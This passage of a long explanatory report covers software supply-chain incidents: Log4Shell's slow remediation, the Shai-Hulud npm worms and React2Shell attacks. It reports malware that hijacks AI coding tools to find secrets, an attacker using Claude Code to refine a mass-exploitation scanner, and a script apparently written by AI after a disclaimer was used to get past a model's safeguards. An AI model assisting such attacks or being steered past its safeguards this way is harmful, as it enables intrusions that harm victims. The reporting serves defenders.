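Google's initial count was too high because it included users of two Log4j components, both of which were listed in the flaw's CVE record. After the record was corrected to list only log4j-core, Google lowered its count to just over 17,000 packages, or about 4%, which is still twice the average.

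About 7,000 of the original 35,863 packages used Log4j directly. The other four-fifths used it indirectly, most often five levels down in their chain of dependencies and sometimes nine. Google made this split before the correction, so the proportions for log4j-core alone may be somewhat different. The package count also doesn't measure how many products or servers were affected, because one package may run on a million machines and another on none.

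Christian Grobmeier, one of the maintainers, answered many questions from worried users. In *Teaching Logging*, he recalls his surprise that people often didn't know whether they had Log4j. One remedy is a software bill of materials, a list of all the components in a product. The Board spoke to groups representing organisations that already used such lists, but none reported having used them to find Log4j. The lists lacked version numbers and described components inconsistently. Log4j's own list has another limit, according to the project's slides at FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers. Log4j doesn't bundle its dependencies, so the versions on its list are "just a suggestion", and the finished product may contain different ones.

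### Why each layer adds months

In the hospital example, the search library's maintainers first have to publish a release with the repaired Log4j. The reporting tool's developers can then adopt that release and publish their own. The hospital has nothing to install until the booking program's maker has done the same.

Java's conventions make this slower. A Java package usually names an exact version of each dependency, so somebody has to change the number by hand at every level. JavaScript packages often accept a range of versions, and the next build picks up the newest one automatically. Google notes that this brings in new problems as quickly as new fixes. The maker of the booking program can avoid waiting for the packages it depends on by naming the fixed version of Log4j in its own list, which overrides any version named further down. But it first has to know that its program contains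 Log4j, and then test whether the search library works with the new version.

Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Sight, Still at Risk*, measured the delay across 132,000 Java projects and 2,676 vulnerabilities of all kinds. They counted the flawed package as level 0, its direct users as level 1 and so on. The average time from publication of a flaw to a fixed release was roughly

8 months + 6 months × level

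The booking program is at level 3, where the average was 792 days and the median 355. At level 5, where Google most often found Log4j, the average was 1,145 days, or just over three years.

Maintainers deep in the chain don't seem to be especially slow. At every level from 1 to 10, the median gap between a package's last faulty release and its first clean one was around 40 days. Przymus and colleagues conclude that most of the delay comes from waiting for other levels. However, the average gaps for levels 0 to 5 add up to only 569 days, about half of the 1,145. This is probably partly because many packages published several more faulty releases before a clean one, and the gap is measured only from the last of them. These figures also treat every project with a flawed dependency as vulnerable.

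Log4Shell got far more attention than an ordinary flaw, and direct users updated faster. *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven* (2025) found that direct users in general took a median of 151 days to adopt an available fix. In *Mining for Lags in Updating Critical Security Threats*, Tanaka, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) found that 73% of packages updated Log4j within three months and 95% within a year. The median was 10 days for small updates and 109 days for moves to a new major version.

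Tanaka and colleagues collected 10,650 packages that used log4j-core, but recorded only 2,210 updates from a vulnerable version to a safe one. Their percentages appear to refer to those updates, so the 95% probably doesn't describe all the packages. Some of the others presumably dropped Log4j or began with a safe version. Others have probably had no new release since 2021, and any package that depends on one of these will keep the vulnerable Log4j until somebody replaces that dependency.

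### What the response cost

On 17 December CISA gave civilian federal agencies two weeks to deal with the flaw. One cabinet department told the Board it had spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, about a year's work for 16 full-time employees. Many organisations could not get an updated product from their suppliers, so they blocked suspicious traffic with web application firewalls, deleted the faulty code by hand or took machines off the network.

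As with SolarWinds, organisations had to do much of this work whether or not anyone had attacked them. The Board heard that the work lasted weeks or months and delayed other tasks, including fixing other vulnerabilities. Log4Shell therefore probably left some systems open to attacks unrelated to Log4j. The Board also reported burnout among security staff. It did not estimate the total cost, and the 33,000 hours spent by one large department are a poor guide to the workload at a small company.

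### Attempts, break-ins and losses

Most figures for Log4Shell attacks count attempts. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw 400 a second five days after disclosure. IT Pro's *A concerning number of Log4j downloads are still vulnerable four years on* gives nearly one million in the first 72 hours, or about four a second. The figures differ so much largely because each observer sees only its own part of the internet.

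Security researchers were also scanning for vulnerable systems, so many of the attempts were not hostile. Akamai, another company that carries web traffic, traced about 57% of the activity it saw in the first week to known malicious sources. Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues (2022), in *The Race to the Vulnerable*, followed the scanning for two months and found that security researchers soon lost interest but malicious scanning continued.

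Attempts to exploit Log4Shell continued for years. In *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope*, Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2026) monitored 209 internet addresses in India from December 2021 to October 2025. They recorded 704,407 connections that carried an attempt to exploit the flaw. More than half arrived in 2023, but six addresses in Poland sent 95% of that year's attempts, so the peak mostly reflects the activity of a few machines. None of the recorded attempts led to a break-in, because the 209 addresses had no real services behind them.

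Nobody has a comparable count of break-ins. The Board found no central record of them, most victims had no duty to report them, and many organisations didn't record whether an intruder had used Log4j. The Board did learn of several ransomware cases in early 2022, of criminals who used hacked servers to mine cryptocurrency, and of state-backed attackers. IBM describes a case in which Iranian attackers entered through an unpatched VMware Horizon server, which lets staff use their work desktops remotely. They installed mining software and then moved deeper into the network.

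IT Pro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?* reports that the security company Contrast Security monitored applications in late 2024 and found that unprotected ones faced more than two successful exploit attempts a month on average. If that rate were typical, there would be a vast number of unreported break-ins. However, Contrast sells protection against such attacks, and it may count an attempt as successful when it reaches the faulty code, even if the attacker gains nothing from it.

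Losses from Log4Shell are even harder to count because organizations mostly absorbed them into ordinary staff budgets, whereas NotPetya's victims reported their losses to investors.

### Was the alarm exaggerated?

In December 2021 the security company Check Point called the potential damage "incalculable", and Jen Easterly, the head of CISA, said the flaw was one of the most serious she had seen in her career. Seven months later the Board wrote that it knew of no significant Log4j-based attacks on critical infrastructure and that, "somewhat surprisingly", attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted. The Board had access to classified information, and US intelligence agencies told it that their analysis did not contradict the facts in its report.

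The experts who predicted a wave of disasters were wrong, at least about the first seven months. The response may still have been worthwhile, because thousands of people spent their Christmas holidays fixing the flaw and nobody knows how many attacks they prevented. Israeli officials told the Board that they had seen about three million attempts and had quickly dealt with the successful ones because they had the right people in place. Firewalls also protected many servers. With so little reporting, the Board could easily have missed break-ins, particularly at small organisations.

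A shortage of skilled labour among the attackers probably also kept the number of break-ins down. Scanning the whole internet was already easy and automatic in 2021, but turning a response from an unknown server into a useful break-in took skill, because attackers had to learn how each product used Log4j and then find their way around each victim's network. Sophos saw a wave of attacks on VMware Horizon servers begin on 19 January 2022, nearly six weeks after the disclosure. The PaperCut attacker, who had AI agents to do this work, made the first break-in after four days. This is one campaign and a different flaw, but it suggests that the low number of known break-ins in 2021 is a poor guide to what would happen with a similar flaw today.

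### The volunteers in the middle

Grobmeier learned how far Log4j had spread when he went to help his son with Minecraft and saw a warning about the flaw on the screen. In GitHub's *Inside the breach that broke the internet*, he remembers telling his son, "I'm sorry, it's my fault."

The Log4j maintainers released a fix 16 days after the first report of the flaw, but they couldn't make anyone install it. ASIS International's *The Aftermath of Log4Shell* cites February 2022 testimony to the US Senate by David Nalley, Apache's president, that more than a month after the fix, people were still downloading unpatched versions 10,000 times an hour, about 30% of all Log4j downloads.

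The Board said volunteers would need sustained funding and expert help to produce code that specialists had properly checked. Some of that support now exists, including a GitHub fund for open-source security. In *Lessons from Log4Shell*, Piotr Karwasz, who heads Apache's logging work, describes how the team spent years rebuilding the project to prepare for the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which he thinks Log4Shell helped bring about. Log4j now accepts new modules only if they have a maintainer and a proven group of users. That rule is much stricter than its practice in 2013, when it accepted a contribution within a day.

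More money doesn't remove the dependence on a few people. A 2025 German radio programme about Grobmeier was called "The Most Important Hobby in the World". In *The Weight of Maintainership* he writes that it covered his feelings of burnout and the question "Who will fix it when I stop?", which he thinks all maintainers ask themselves.

### Halfway through the decade

The Board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for many years, "perhaps a decade or longer". Five years after the disclosure, that forecast looks sound.

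Sonatype, which runs Maven Central and sells tools for managing dependencies, has the longest record. It found that vulnerable versions made up 40% of Log4j downloads in 2022 and 13% in 2024, according to SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later*. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* puts the 2025 share at about 13% again, or some 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads. Among the ten countries with the most developers, the share ranged from 8% to 29% and was highest in India. Woollacott (2026), in *One-in-ten log4j-core downloads are still vulnerable*, reports a share of about 10% in December 2026, still millions of downloads a month.

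The share of Log4j downloads that were vulnerable fell by two-thirds from 2022 to 2024, but by only about a quarter over the next two years. If it keeps falling at the more recent rate, it will halve roughly every five years, and about 5% of downloads will still be vulnerable in December 2031, ten years after the disclosure. This projection is rough, partly because the 2026 figure covers log4j-core and the earlier ones may include other parts of Log4j.

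Download counts are also an imperfect measure of how many systems are at risk. An automated build may download the same old version every night for a program nobody uses, while a forgotten server set up in 2020 downloads nothing. Direct counts of systems are rarer, but they also show that the flaw has persisted. Singh and colleagues cite an estimate of 125,000 potentially vulnerable servers in December 2023. Contrast Security found vulnerable versions in 12% of the Java applications it monitored in late 2024.

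Attackers still exploit such systems. In October 2026, *Пятилетняя дыра открыла хакеру доступ к серверам с 6,8 миллиона документов* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report filed under Log4Shell, described an intruder who had used a five-year-old hole to reach servers with 6.8 million documents. Investigators had not found signs of mass copying. A month later, *BO Team Used Log4Shell to Breach a Russian Developer* (Reyes, 2026) reported that, according to the security company Kaspersky, a hacking group had used Log4Shell and an unpatched VMware server to get into a Russian software developer's build system and the server that signs its programs. Customers rely on the signature to confirm that a program comes from its maker, so anyone who controls such a server could pass off a tampered update as genuine. An attacker can thus use an old, accidental flaw to gain the means for a new supply chain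 attack like the one on SolarWinds.

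## Shai-Hulud: malware that spread itself through software packages

An attacker can sometimes send out a tampered update to a free library with only the access code that a volunteer uses to publish new versions, without breaking into a company's build system or signing server. In September 2025, malware called Shai-Hulud began stealing these codes from programmers and using them to publish infected versions of the programmers' own packages, which then stole more codes from whoever installed them. Like NotPetya, it was a worm, a program that copies itself from victim to victim. It is named after the giant sandworms in the *Dune* novels.

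### What one stolen token can do

A package registry is a public store from which programmers download ready-made code. The largest is npm, the registry for JavaScript. It belongs to GitHub, which also hosts the code of many software projects. According to GitHub, npm receives over 30,000 packages a day.

Maintainers often prove their identity to a registry with a token, a long string of characters that works like a password. Tokens let a build server publish a release without a person present, so people often store them in files on laptops and servers. Anyone who copies a token can publish as its owner.

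Suppose a maintainer has 20 small packages, and 500 packages by other people depend on at least one of them. A thief with the maintainer's token can publish 20 harmful updates within minutes. Anyone who installs one of the 500 may then get the harmful code automatically, even though that package itself hasn't changed. For years npm also ran any installation script that came with a package, so harmful code could run before anyone used the package.

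### Nx: the attack before the worm

Nx is a set of tools for building software, with about six million installs a week. On 26 August 2025 attackers stole the project's npm token through a weakness in its automated workflows and published harmful versions of Nx, which stayed available for four hours. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), the project's account of the attack, lists an overly permissive default setting among the causes. GitHub had tightened that default in February 2023, but only for new repositories (the online folders that hold a project's code), and Nx's was older.

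The malware collected tokens and other secrets and posted them in public repositories under the victims' names. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, counted over 1,700 users whose secrets leaked. The attackers then used the leaked tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public. One organisation had over 700 repositories exposed.

The Nx attack is also the documented link between these attacks and AI, because its malware tried to use AI coding tools already on victims' machines to search for sensitive files. Wiz found that this worked in under a quarter of cases and yielded fewer than 100 valid secrets, while the attack as a whole leaked more than 2,000.

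### September 2025: 500 packages

The Nx attackers had published their harmful versions with one stolen token. Shai-Hulud automated publishing with stolen tokens. When someone installed an infected package, the malware searched for credentials, posted them publicly on GitHub and used any npm token it found to infect the other packages that person maintained.

GitHub learned of the worm on 14 September. Two days later KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, reported at least 187 infected packages, including several from the security company CrowdStrike. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) put the total at over 500 by 23 September. According to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), the company stopped the worm from copying itself by removing more than 500 packages and blocking uploads that contained known traces of the malware.

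Investigators disagree about how the worm started, but both of their explanations could easily be true. Wiz tied it to the Nx attack because of who the victims were. When Wiz checked, almost 100 of the npm tokens leaked in that attack still worked, so the attackers could have used them to start the worm. Unit 42 (2025), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, thought the worm might have begun with fake npm emails asking developers to update their login settings.

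The damage was uneven. UpGuard's *Identifying Companies Affected by the Shai-Hulud NPM Supply Chain Attack* found that a small number of users owned the largest number of exposed repositories. UpGuard called those who also contributed to npm packages "super spreaders".

### November 2025: 12,000 machines

A second version appeared on 24 November. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) combined the lists of several security companies and arrived at 796 infected packages, which together had over 20 million downloads a week. Two reports by Wiz, *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* and *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0*, followed the stolen data. The attack looks very different depending on what one counts:

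| Unit | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Infected packages | 796 | Datadog Security Labs |
| GitHub accounts displaying stolen data | over 500 | Datadog Security Labs |
| Infected machines | over 12,000 | Wiz |
| Public repositories of stolen data | over 30,000 | Wiz |

The number of machines is probably the best measure of harm. Counting repositories would overstate it, because a build server that ran the same job several times could post the same data each time. Counting accounts would understate it, because when the malware found no GitHub credentials on a machine, it posted that machine's data under an earlier victim's account.

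The 20 million weekly downloads are even less useful as a count of victims. Chehab's *Root Cause Analysis* reports that attackers hijacked 17 packages belonging to Postman, a company that makes tools for programmers, and that infected versions were available for about six hours. If infected versions of all 796 packages were available for that long, there were roughly 700,000 downloads of the packages in that time. Many of those must have been of older, clean versions, since Wiz found only about 12,000 infected machines.

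Only 23% of the infections were on developers' own computers, and most of the others were on build servers. Two packages, one from Postman and one from the AsyncAPI project, caused over 60% of all infections, so removing them slowed the spread considerably within hours.

But the worm lingered for a month, with 100 to 200 new repositories of stolen data appearing every day. Wiz traced over 90% of these late infections to an AsyncAPI extension for code editors. The extension's registry had withdrawn the infected version, 1.0.1, and gone back to 1.0.0. Code editors update an extension only when a higher version number is available, so those with 1.0.1 kept it. On 24 December, at Wiz's suggestion, AsyncAPI released a clean version 1.1.0. Editors installed it automatically, and within five days only a handful of new repositories were appearing each day.

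### Developers, employers and wallet owners

The first bystanders were the developers whose credentials Shai-Hulud made public. Any criminal could take them, whereas the xz-utils backdoor only worked with a secret key. By 28 December, over 90% of the leaked npm tokens and over 95% of the GitHub tokens no longer worked, but Wiz found that about half of the leaked credentials for cloud services were still valid. The November version also tried to delete all the files in a user's home folder if it could neither steal anything nor spread.

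A developer's employer could lose control of its code as well. On 25 November, staff at Trigger.dev, which makes tools for programmers, were investigating an unrelated problem when proposed changes to their code began to close by themselves. Dozens of overwrites followed across several repositories, all under one engineer's name.

After the Nx attack, Wiz contacted more than 50 badly affected organisations, and the vast majority said this was the first they had heard of it. In November it was even harder for companies to find out whether they were affected, because their secrets could be in a stranger's account. A company would have had to search all the stolen data to be certain.

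On 24 December, someone published a tampered version of Trust Wallet's browser extension for storing cryptocurrency through the official Chrome Web Store. Thieves emptied 2,520 wallets of about $8.5 million, or roughly $3,400 each, and the owners may never have heard of npm. Trust Wallet had "high confidence" that the theft was likely related to the November worm, which had exposed the company's key for publishing the extension. Wiz found Trust Wallet's store credentials in the leaked data, which makes the link quite convincing. But the data had been public, so someone other than the worm's creator could have used the credentials.

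Trust Wallet promised to reimburse its customers and received over 5,000 claims for the 2,520 wallets. Genuine victims therefore had to wait while the company worked out which claims were duplicates or fraudulent.

### Did AI have a part in Shai-Hulud?

Unit 42 concluded with "moderate confidence" that the attackers had used a language model to help write the September malware, citing comments and emojis in the script. This is weak evidence, because human programmers also write comments and some use emojis. Even if Unit 42 is right, AI helped write a script, which is a much smaller role than directing an attack.

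The worm spread by repeating a fixed series of steps, which needed no AI. CISA and Datadog Security Labs both describe it without mentioning AI. Unlike the PaperCut campaign, Shai-Hulud therefore mainly shows what ordinary automation could already do in 2025.

### LiteLLM and the worms of 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use models from many AI companies through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two harmful versions of it on PyPI, the main Python registry. The attack was not necessarily AI-driven. LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. Its *Security Update* (2026) reports that the project found no signs of tampering in the previous 20 versions and issued a clean release on 30 March.

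PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to a token exposed through Trivy, a tool programmers use to look for security flaws. Attackers also published harmful versions of another package, telnyx. In both cases, the malware stole credentials from people who installed the packages.

In May the security company Aikido discovered another self-spreading attack, Mini Shai-Hulud, which affected over 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, one of them from the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM's *Security Update* explains that LiteLLM was not affected this time because it contacts Mistral's service directly, without using Mistral's package.

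The size of ChainDrop, a worm discovered in August, is less certain. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reports over 400 infected packages. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, published the same day, cites Aikido for a count of over 1,300. The two billion installs are the packages' normal monthly traffic, not a count of infections.

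### What the registries changed

In September 2025 GitHub announced that npm would phase out its old tokens, limit new publishing tokens to seven days and require a second proof of identity from people who publish from their own computers. It introduced the changes gradually to give maintainers time to adapt. According to Hackread's *Shai Hulud npm Worm Impacts 26,000+ Repos in Supply Chain Attack* (2025), npm was going to revoke the old tokens on 9 December, 15 days after the second worm arrived.

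GitHub also encouraged trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts releases directly from a project's approved build system, so the project has no long-lived token for anyone to steal. Users can also check a package's provenance, a signed record of where it was built. The harmful Nx versions had no such record, which helped the project recognise them, but npm still let people install them.

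A valid provenance record doesn't prove that a package is safe either. In August 2026, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of one package, all with valid provenance. Presumably the attackers had inserted their code into the project's build process or taken control of it. Provenance also would not have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, because attackers inserted it during the build.

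npm scans every new version for malware, but a person confirms each detection before anyone removes the package. GitHub points out that even a 1% rate of false alarms would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day. The scanner does miss things. Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports that in September 2026 Aikido found an already documented version of the worm in four new npm releases. Four is a small number, and nobody writes a news story about the malware that a scanner stops, but a scanner ought to recognise a worm that researchers have already described.

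Since May 2026, GitHub has also let maintainers require a second approval before a new version goes live, so a thief with only a stolen token can't release anything. This requirement would have stopped the Nx attackers, but maintainers have to turn it on themselves. In June the company announced that version 12 of npm would no longer run installation scripts unless the user approved them. That change is likely to help more people, because it protects users who have never read any security advice.

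In July GitHub's updating tool, Dependabot, began waiting three days before suggesting ordinary new versions, though it still suggests security fixes immediately. A three-day wait would have avoided the harmful versions of Nx, LiteLLM and Postman's packages, which were all gone within hours. It doesn't protect a programmer who installs a new package by hand, and ChainDrop still infected hundreds of packages a few weeks after Dependabot's change. The wait also helps only if somebody notices the malware within three days, and the xz-utils backdoor went unnoticed for five weeks.

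## React2Shell: rapid mass attacks and an outage caused by the defence

Dependabot exempts security fixes from its three-day wait for good reason. On 3 December 2025 the team behind the web library React published a fix for a flaw that let strangers run commands on other people's servers. Attacks began within hours, and by the next afternoon anyone could download a working exploit. A server owner who waited three days to install the fix would still have been vulnerable when the mass attacks began.

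Most people call CVE-2025-55182 React2Shell. Like Log4Shell, it was an accidental flaw in code that many owners had received as part of other software. Unlike the Log4Shell attackers in 2021, some of the React2Shell attackers had capable AI tools, and investigators have learned a little about how they used them. Cloudflare also caused some of the harm when it broke part of its own network while trying to protect its customers.

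### Why careful developers were exposed

React originally ran mainly in the visitor's browser. React Server Components, a newer part, lets developers run some of the code on the server. The browser and the server then have to exchange data, so React rebuilds the data from each incoming message. The faulty versions did not check these messages properly, so an attacker could make the server run their commands by sending a single message, without an account or password.

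The advisory from React (2025) warned that an application might be vulnerable if it supported Server Components, even if its developers had not written any of the server functions that such messages are meant to call. Many developers had that support because they used a framework, a ready-made structure for a web application. A developer could set up a new site with Next.js, a popular framework, write one page of text and have a server that was open to attack. Microsoft's *Defending against the CVE-2025-55182 (React2Shell) vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025) confirms that default configurations were vulnerable even if the developer had made no mistake. Besides Next.js, React listed five other affected frameworks and tools.

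The flaw did not affect applications that used React only in the browser. The primary school's website, for instance, was safe because it gets React through WordPress but runs PHP on the server. React's large number of users is therefore a poor guide to how many were in danger.

### From a private report to mass attacks

Lachlan Davidson, a security researcher from New Zealand, reported the flaw on 29 November to Meta, the company that created React. Meta's researchers confirmed it the next day. The React team had a fix by 1 December and spent two days testing it with hosting companies and other open-source projects before publishing it on 3 December. The fix came out four days after Davidson's report, compared with 16 days for Log4Shell.

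The first attackers were just as quick. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports scanning and attempted break-ins within hours, some from infrastructure associated with Asian hacking groups. Amazon's security team recognised two groups linked to the Chinese state, Earth Lamia and Jackpot Panda.

Yet the first working public exploit appeared only on 4 December. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) reports that the company had confirmed the exploit worked as of 4:30 p.m. US Eastern time. Anyone who attacked before then had either written a private exploit or was using one that didn't work. Amazon saw some of them debugging broken exploits on live targets, according to Security Boulevard's *Cloudflare Forces Widespread Outage to Mitigate Exploitation of Maximum Severity Vulnerability* (2025).

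On 5 December Davidson published his own exploit, and CISA added React2Shell to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use. OpenText's *React2Shell exploitation escalates into large-scale global attacks, forcing emergency mitigation* reported that federal agencies at first had until 26 December to install the fix, but CISA soon changed the deadline to 12 December. Trend Micro's *CVE-2025-55182* describes a surge in attempts to exploit the flaw between 5 and 8 December. When the security company Darktrace set up a decoy server, the first attacker arrived within two minutes, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *React2Shell Reflections*.

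CrowdSec's report on a later flaw, *PHP2Shell (CVE-2026-109618, CVE-2026-109619)* (2026), gives the best figure for the growth of the attacks. CrowdSec collects attack data from thousands of servers and found that the number of sources attacking React2Shell grew 27-fold between the second and the sixth day, an average of about 2.3-fold a day. The sources are internet addresses, and one operator can control hundreds of them. Some of the same machines attacked PHP in October 2026.

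Ordinary patching could not keep up with attacks this fast. If owners had patched at the 30-day half-life used earlier, 98% of systems would still have been unpatched when the working exploit came out, and 89% on 8 December. On that day the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet, found over 165,000 IP addresses and 644,000 domains still vulnerable, according to Sophos' *React2Shell flaw (CVE-2025-55182) exploited for remote code execution*.

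Owners who had patched promptly had to patch again after React announced more flaws in the same packages on 11 December. These flaws could let an attacker freeze a server or read its source code. The first fix for one of them was incomplete, so an owner who installed every fix as it came out had to update three times, almost as often as Log4j users had to four years earlier.

### Spies, coin miners and a vandal with good advice

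SecurityWeek reported that Google had counted five China-linked groups exploiting the flaw. The spies that Cloudflare tracked in the first days concentrated on networks in Taiwan, Vietnam, Japan, New Zealand and Xinjiang, and avoided the rest of China. They also targeted a national authority in charge of uranium imports and exports.

Criminals were mostly opportunistic. Trend Micro found no clear preference for a country or industry in two campaigns it followed. Most of the harmful programs Microsoft saw were coin miners, which use a victim's computer to earn cryptocurrency. Other attackers looked for passwords and keys to cloud and AI services, which they could use to get into other systems.

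Several attackers could target the same server at once. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), by JPCERT/CC, Japan's centre for handling computer security incidents, describes one such case. Someone installed a cryptocurrency miner on the server on the afternoon of 5 December. Over the next two days, attackers added more miners, a backdoor reportedly used by one spy group and a downloader reportedly used by another. The server received suspicious requests from more than 100 IP addresses.

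On the evening of 7 December, another intruder replaced the site's page with a warning in four languages to install the fix immediately. A user reported the change, which led the owner to discover the break-ins 54 hours after the first one. Without the defacement, the backdoors would probably have stayed hidden for longer. JPCERT/CC found similar warnings on other sites in Japan and abroad.

As with Log4Shell, the largest figures are for attempts, not break-ins. Cloudflare's React2Shell rules matched 582 million requests by 11 December. The busiest hour had 12.7 million, or about 3,500 a second, compared with the 400 a second that Cloudflare saw five days after Log4Shell. But many of the React2Shell requests were probably not hostile, because several of the ten most common tools in the traffic identified themselves as security scanners.

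Microsoft found several hundred compromised machines across a diverse set of organisations. It said most of the successful exploits it saw came from red teams, which are security staff or contractors who attack an organisation with its permission to test its defences. One criminal operation broke into more than 900 organisations, and another infected 91 machines. Even with no overlap, these counts add up to fewer than 2,000 victims. The real total is surely higher, since each count covers either one company's customers or one attacker. CISA's record, as reproduced in the GCVE database, shows that ransomware groups have also used the flaw, but not how often.

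### AI-written exploits that did not work

People began posting exploits on GitHub as soon as the flaw was public. In *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub*, Baines, of the security company VulnCheck, called the first wave "almost entirely useless AI-generated exploits". VulnCheck's staff check published exploits by hand, and by noon on 10 December they had accepted 128 for React2Shell and rejected 127. The rejected exploits included fakes and misleading code of all kinds, so 127 is not a count of AI-written exploits. Not every accepted exploit mattered much, since 93 of the 128 had at most one star, which GitHub users give to projects they like.

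The failures were partly due to how React released its fix. Miggo's *Red Herrings and AI Slop Debunking React2Shell Misinformation* explains that the fix came in a patch of about 700 lines, along with many unrelated changes. People who compared the old and new code to find the flaw often picked the wrong part. Many then tested their exploits on servers built with a weakness that real ones didn't have. Human researchers made these mistakes too, but AI let people who could not judge an exploit publish a convincing one in minutes.

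A broken exploit can still do harm. An administrator may try it on the company's server, see nothing happen and conclude the server is safe. Someone who writes firewall rules may block the broken exploit and miss the real one. In July 2025, before React2Shell, h0wdy and hrbrmstr (2025) warned in *The PoC Pollution Problem* that broken AI-written exploits were wasting the time of people who build such defences and leaving dangerous blind spots.

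Amazon's observations show that the useless exploits wasted attackers' time too, and nobody has measured which side lost more. After 4 December the attackers probably had the advantage, because they needed only one exploit that worked, while defenders still had to sort through all the exploits.

### What the attackers used AI for

The speed of the attacks is not evidence of AI use, because scanning for Log4Shell took off just as quickly. The strongest evidence that AI was used in the React2Shell attacks comes from files that an attacker left exposed on a server.

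The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes a server its investigators found, which held more than 13,000 files from an operation that could scan millions of systems. The server's logs recorded at least 900 break-ins. They also included transcripts in which the operator used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to understand the scanner's code, work out why it missed some targets and plan improvements. The operator had a second AI tool, the agent program OpenClaw, on the same machine.

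A member of the team told iTnews (*Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op*) that Claude helped with the engineering, while the operator's own software did the scanning and exploitation. AI had a smaller role here than in the PaperCut campaign, where AI agents carried out the break-ins. Claude's help may still have been important, since the operator was competent but relied on it for troubleshooting. There is no way to tell how many of the 900 break-ins would have happened without it.

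Like the SolarWinds attackers, Bissa's operator broke into many systems, then concentrated on a few victims, mainly in finance, cryptocurrency and retail. But the operator also kept the passwords and keys of the less interesting victims. The operator's online storage held over 30,000 differently named settings files, uploaded in April 2026, more than four months after the fix. The server also held a tax-advice firm's records, with Social Security numbers, tax documents and bank details. The people in those records had no say in what software the firm used, and they can't change a Social Security number as easily as a password.

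The operation that infected 91 machines was much cruder. Bill and Jones (2026), in *AI/LLM-Generated Malware Used to Exploit React2Shell*, examined a script that someone tried to run on one of Darktrace's decoy servers. It had unusually thorough comments and the label "Educational/Research Purpose Only". They think the label came from an attempt to get past an AI model's safeguards. AI-detection software also classified the script as likely AI-written. Such software is unreliable, but the three signs together make AI authorship fairly likely. They also conclude that a single session with a model was enough to produce the script, but the script alone can't prove this.

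The attacker's mining account showed total earnings of about £5. The victims must have lost far more. If cleaning each machine took one hour of a technician's time at £30, the bill for 91 machines would be £2,730, over 500 times what the attacker made. AI can make attacks like this worth trying for people who would otherwise not bother, and these attacks can do just as much harm when the attacker earns very little.

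Other judgements about whether AI was used are based only on style. Trend Micro thought AI had helped with one attacker's script because the script contained long explanations of obvious things and verified a download only after running it. GreyNoise's *React2Shell Payload Analysis* judged a different script "almost certainly human-crafted" and the work of someone with years of practice.

### Cloudflare's 25 minutes

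The React team had told hosting companies about the flaw early so that they could block attacks while site owners installed the fix. Vercel, the company behind Next.js, added a filter for every site it hosts, but its *Summary of CVE-2025-55182* warned customers not to rely on the filter for full protection. Cloudflare added rules to its web application firewall for both free and paying customers.

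Cloudflare (2025) published its account of the 5 December outage. Its firewall keeps the contents of a request in memory while checking them, and until then it could hold up to 128 kilobytes. Next.js accepts up to one megabyte by default, so Cloudflare began raising its limit to match, a few servers at a time.

During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. They didn't need the tool at that moment, so they turned it off. This second change went through a different system, which sends new settings to every server within seconds.

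The tool depended on a rule that ran another set of rules and collected their results. Cloudflare had switched off rules many times, but never a rule of this type. When the engineers switched this one off, Cloudflare's older server software correctly skipped the other set of rules but still looked for their results. Because there were none, it failed and sent visitors an error page. The bug had been there for years. Cloudflare's newer software, written in a language that prevents this kind of error, kept working.

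The setting went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network a minute later. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal at 09:12. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic, so the 25-minute outage was roughly equivalent to losing all traffic for seven minutes. Two weeks later Cloudflare described the 28% as a share of applications, which is a different measure because some sites have much more traffic than others.

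The outage affected only sites that were on the older software and used Cloudflare's standard set of firewall rules, which is for paying customers. A shop that had never used React could therefore lose 25 minutes of orders because Cloudflare was protecting other sites.

Cloudflare could probably have avoided the outage without delaying its defence. It was right to hurry, since attacks were multiplying and 25 minutes offline is much better than an intruder who goes unnoticed for 54 hours. But the urgent change, a larger memory limit, went out gradually and didn't cause the outage. The sites went down because engineers switched off a testing tool, a change that protected no one and could also have been made gradually. The alerts went off after only three minutes, so a five-minute trial on a small share of servers would probably have caught the problem.

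On 18 November, another security-related change had spread through Cloudflare's whole network at once and caused an outage of about two hours and ten minutes. The company had promised safeguards but had not finished them by 5 December. On 19 December it gave this work priority over everything else, under the name "Code Orange: Fail Small", and its *Post Mortem* page now lists the work as complete.

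## The PHP flaws of October 2026: discovery, leak and shutdown

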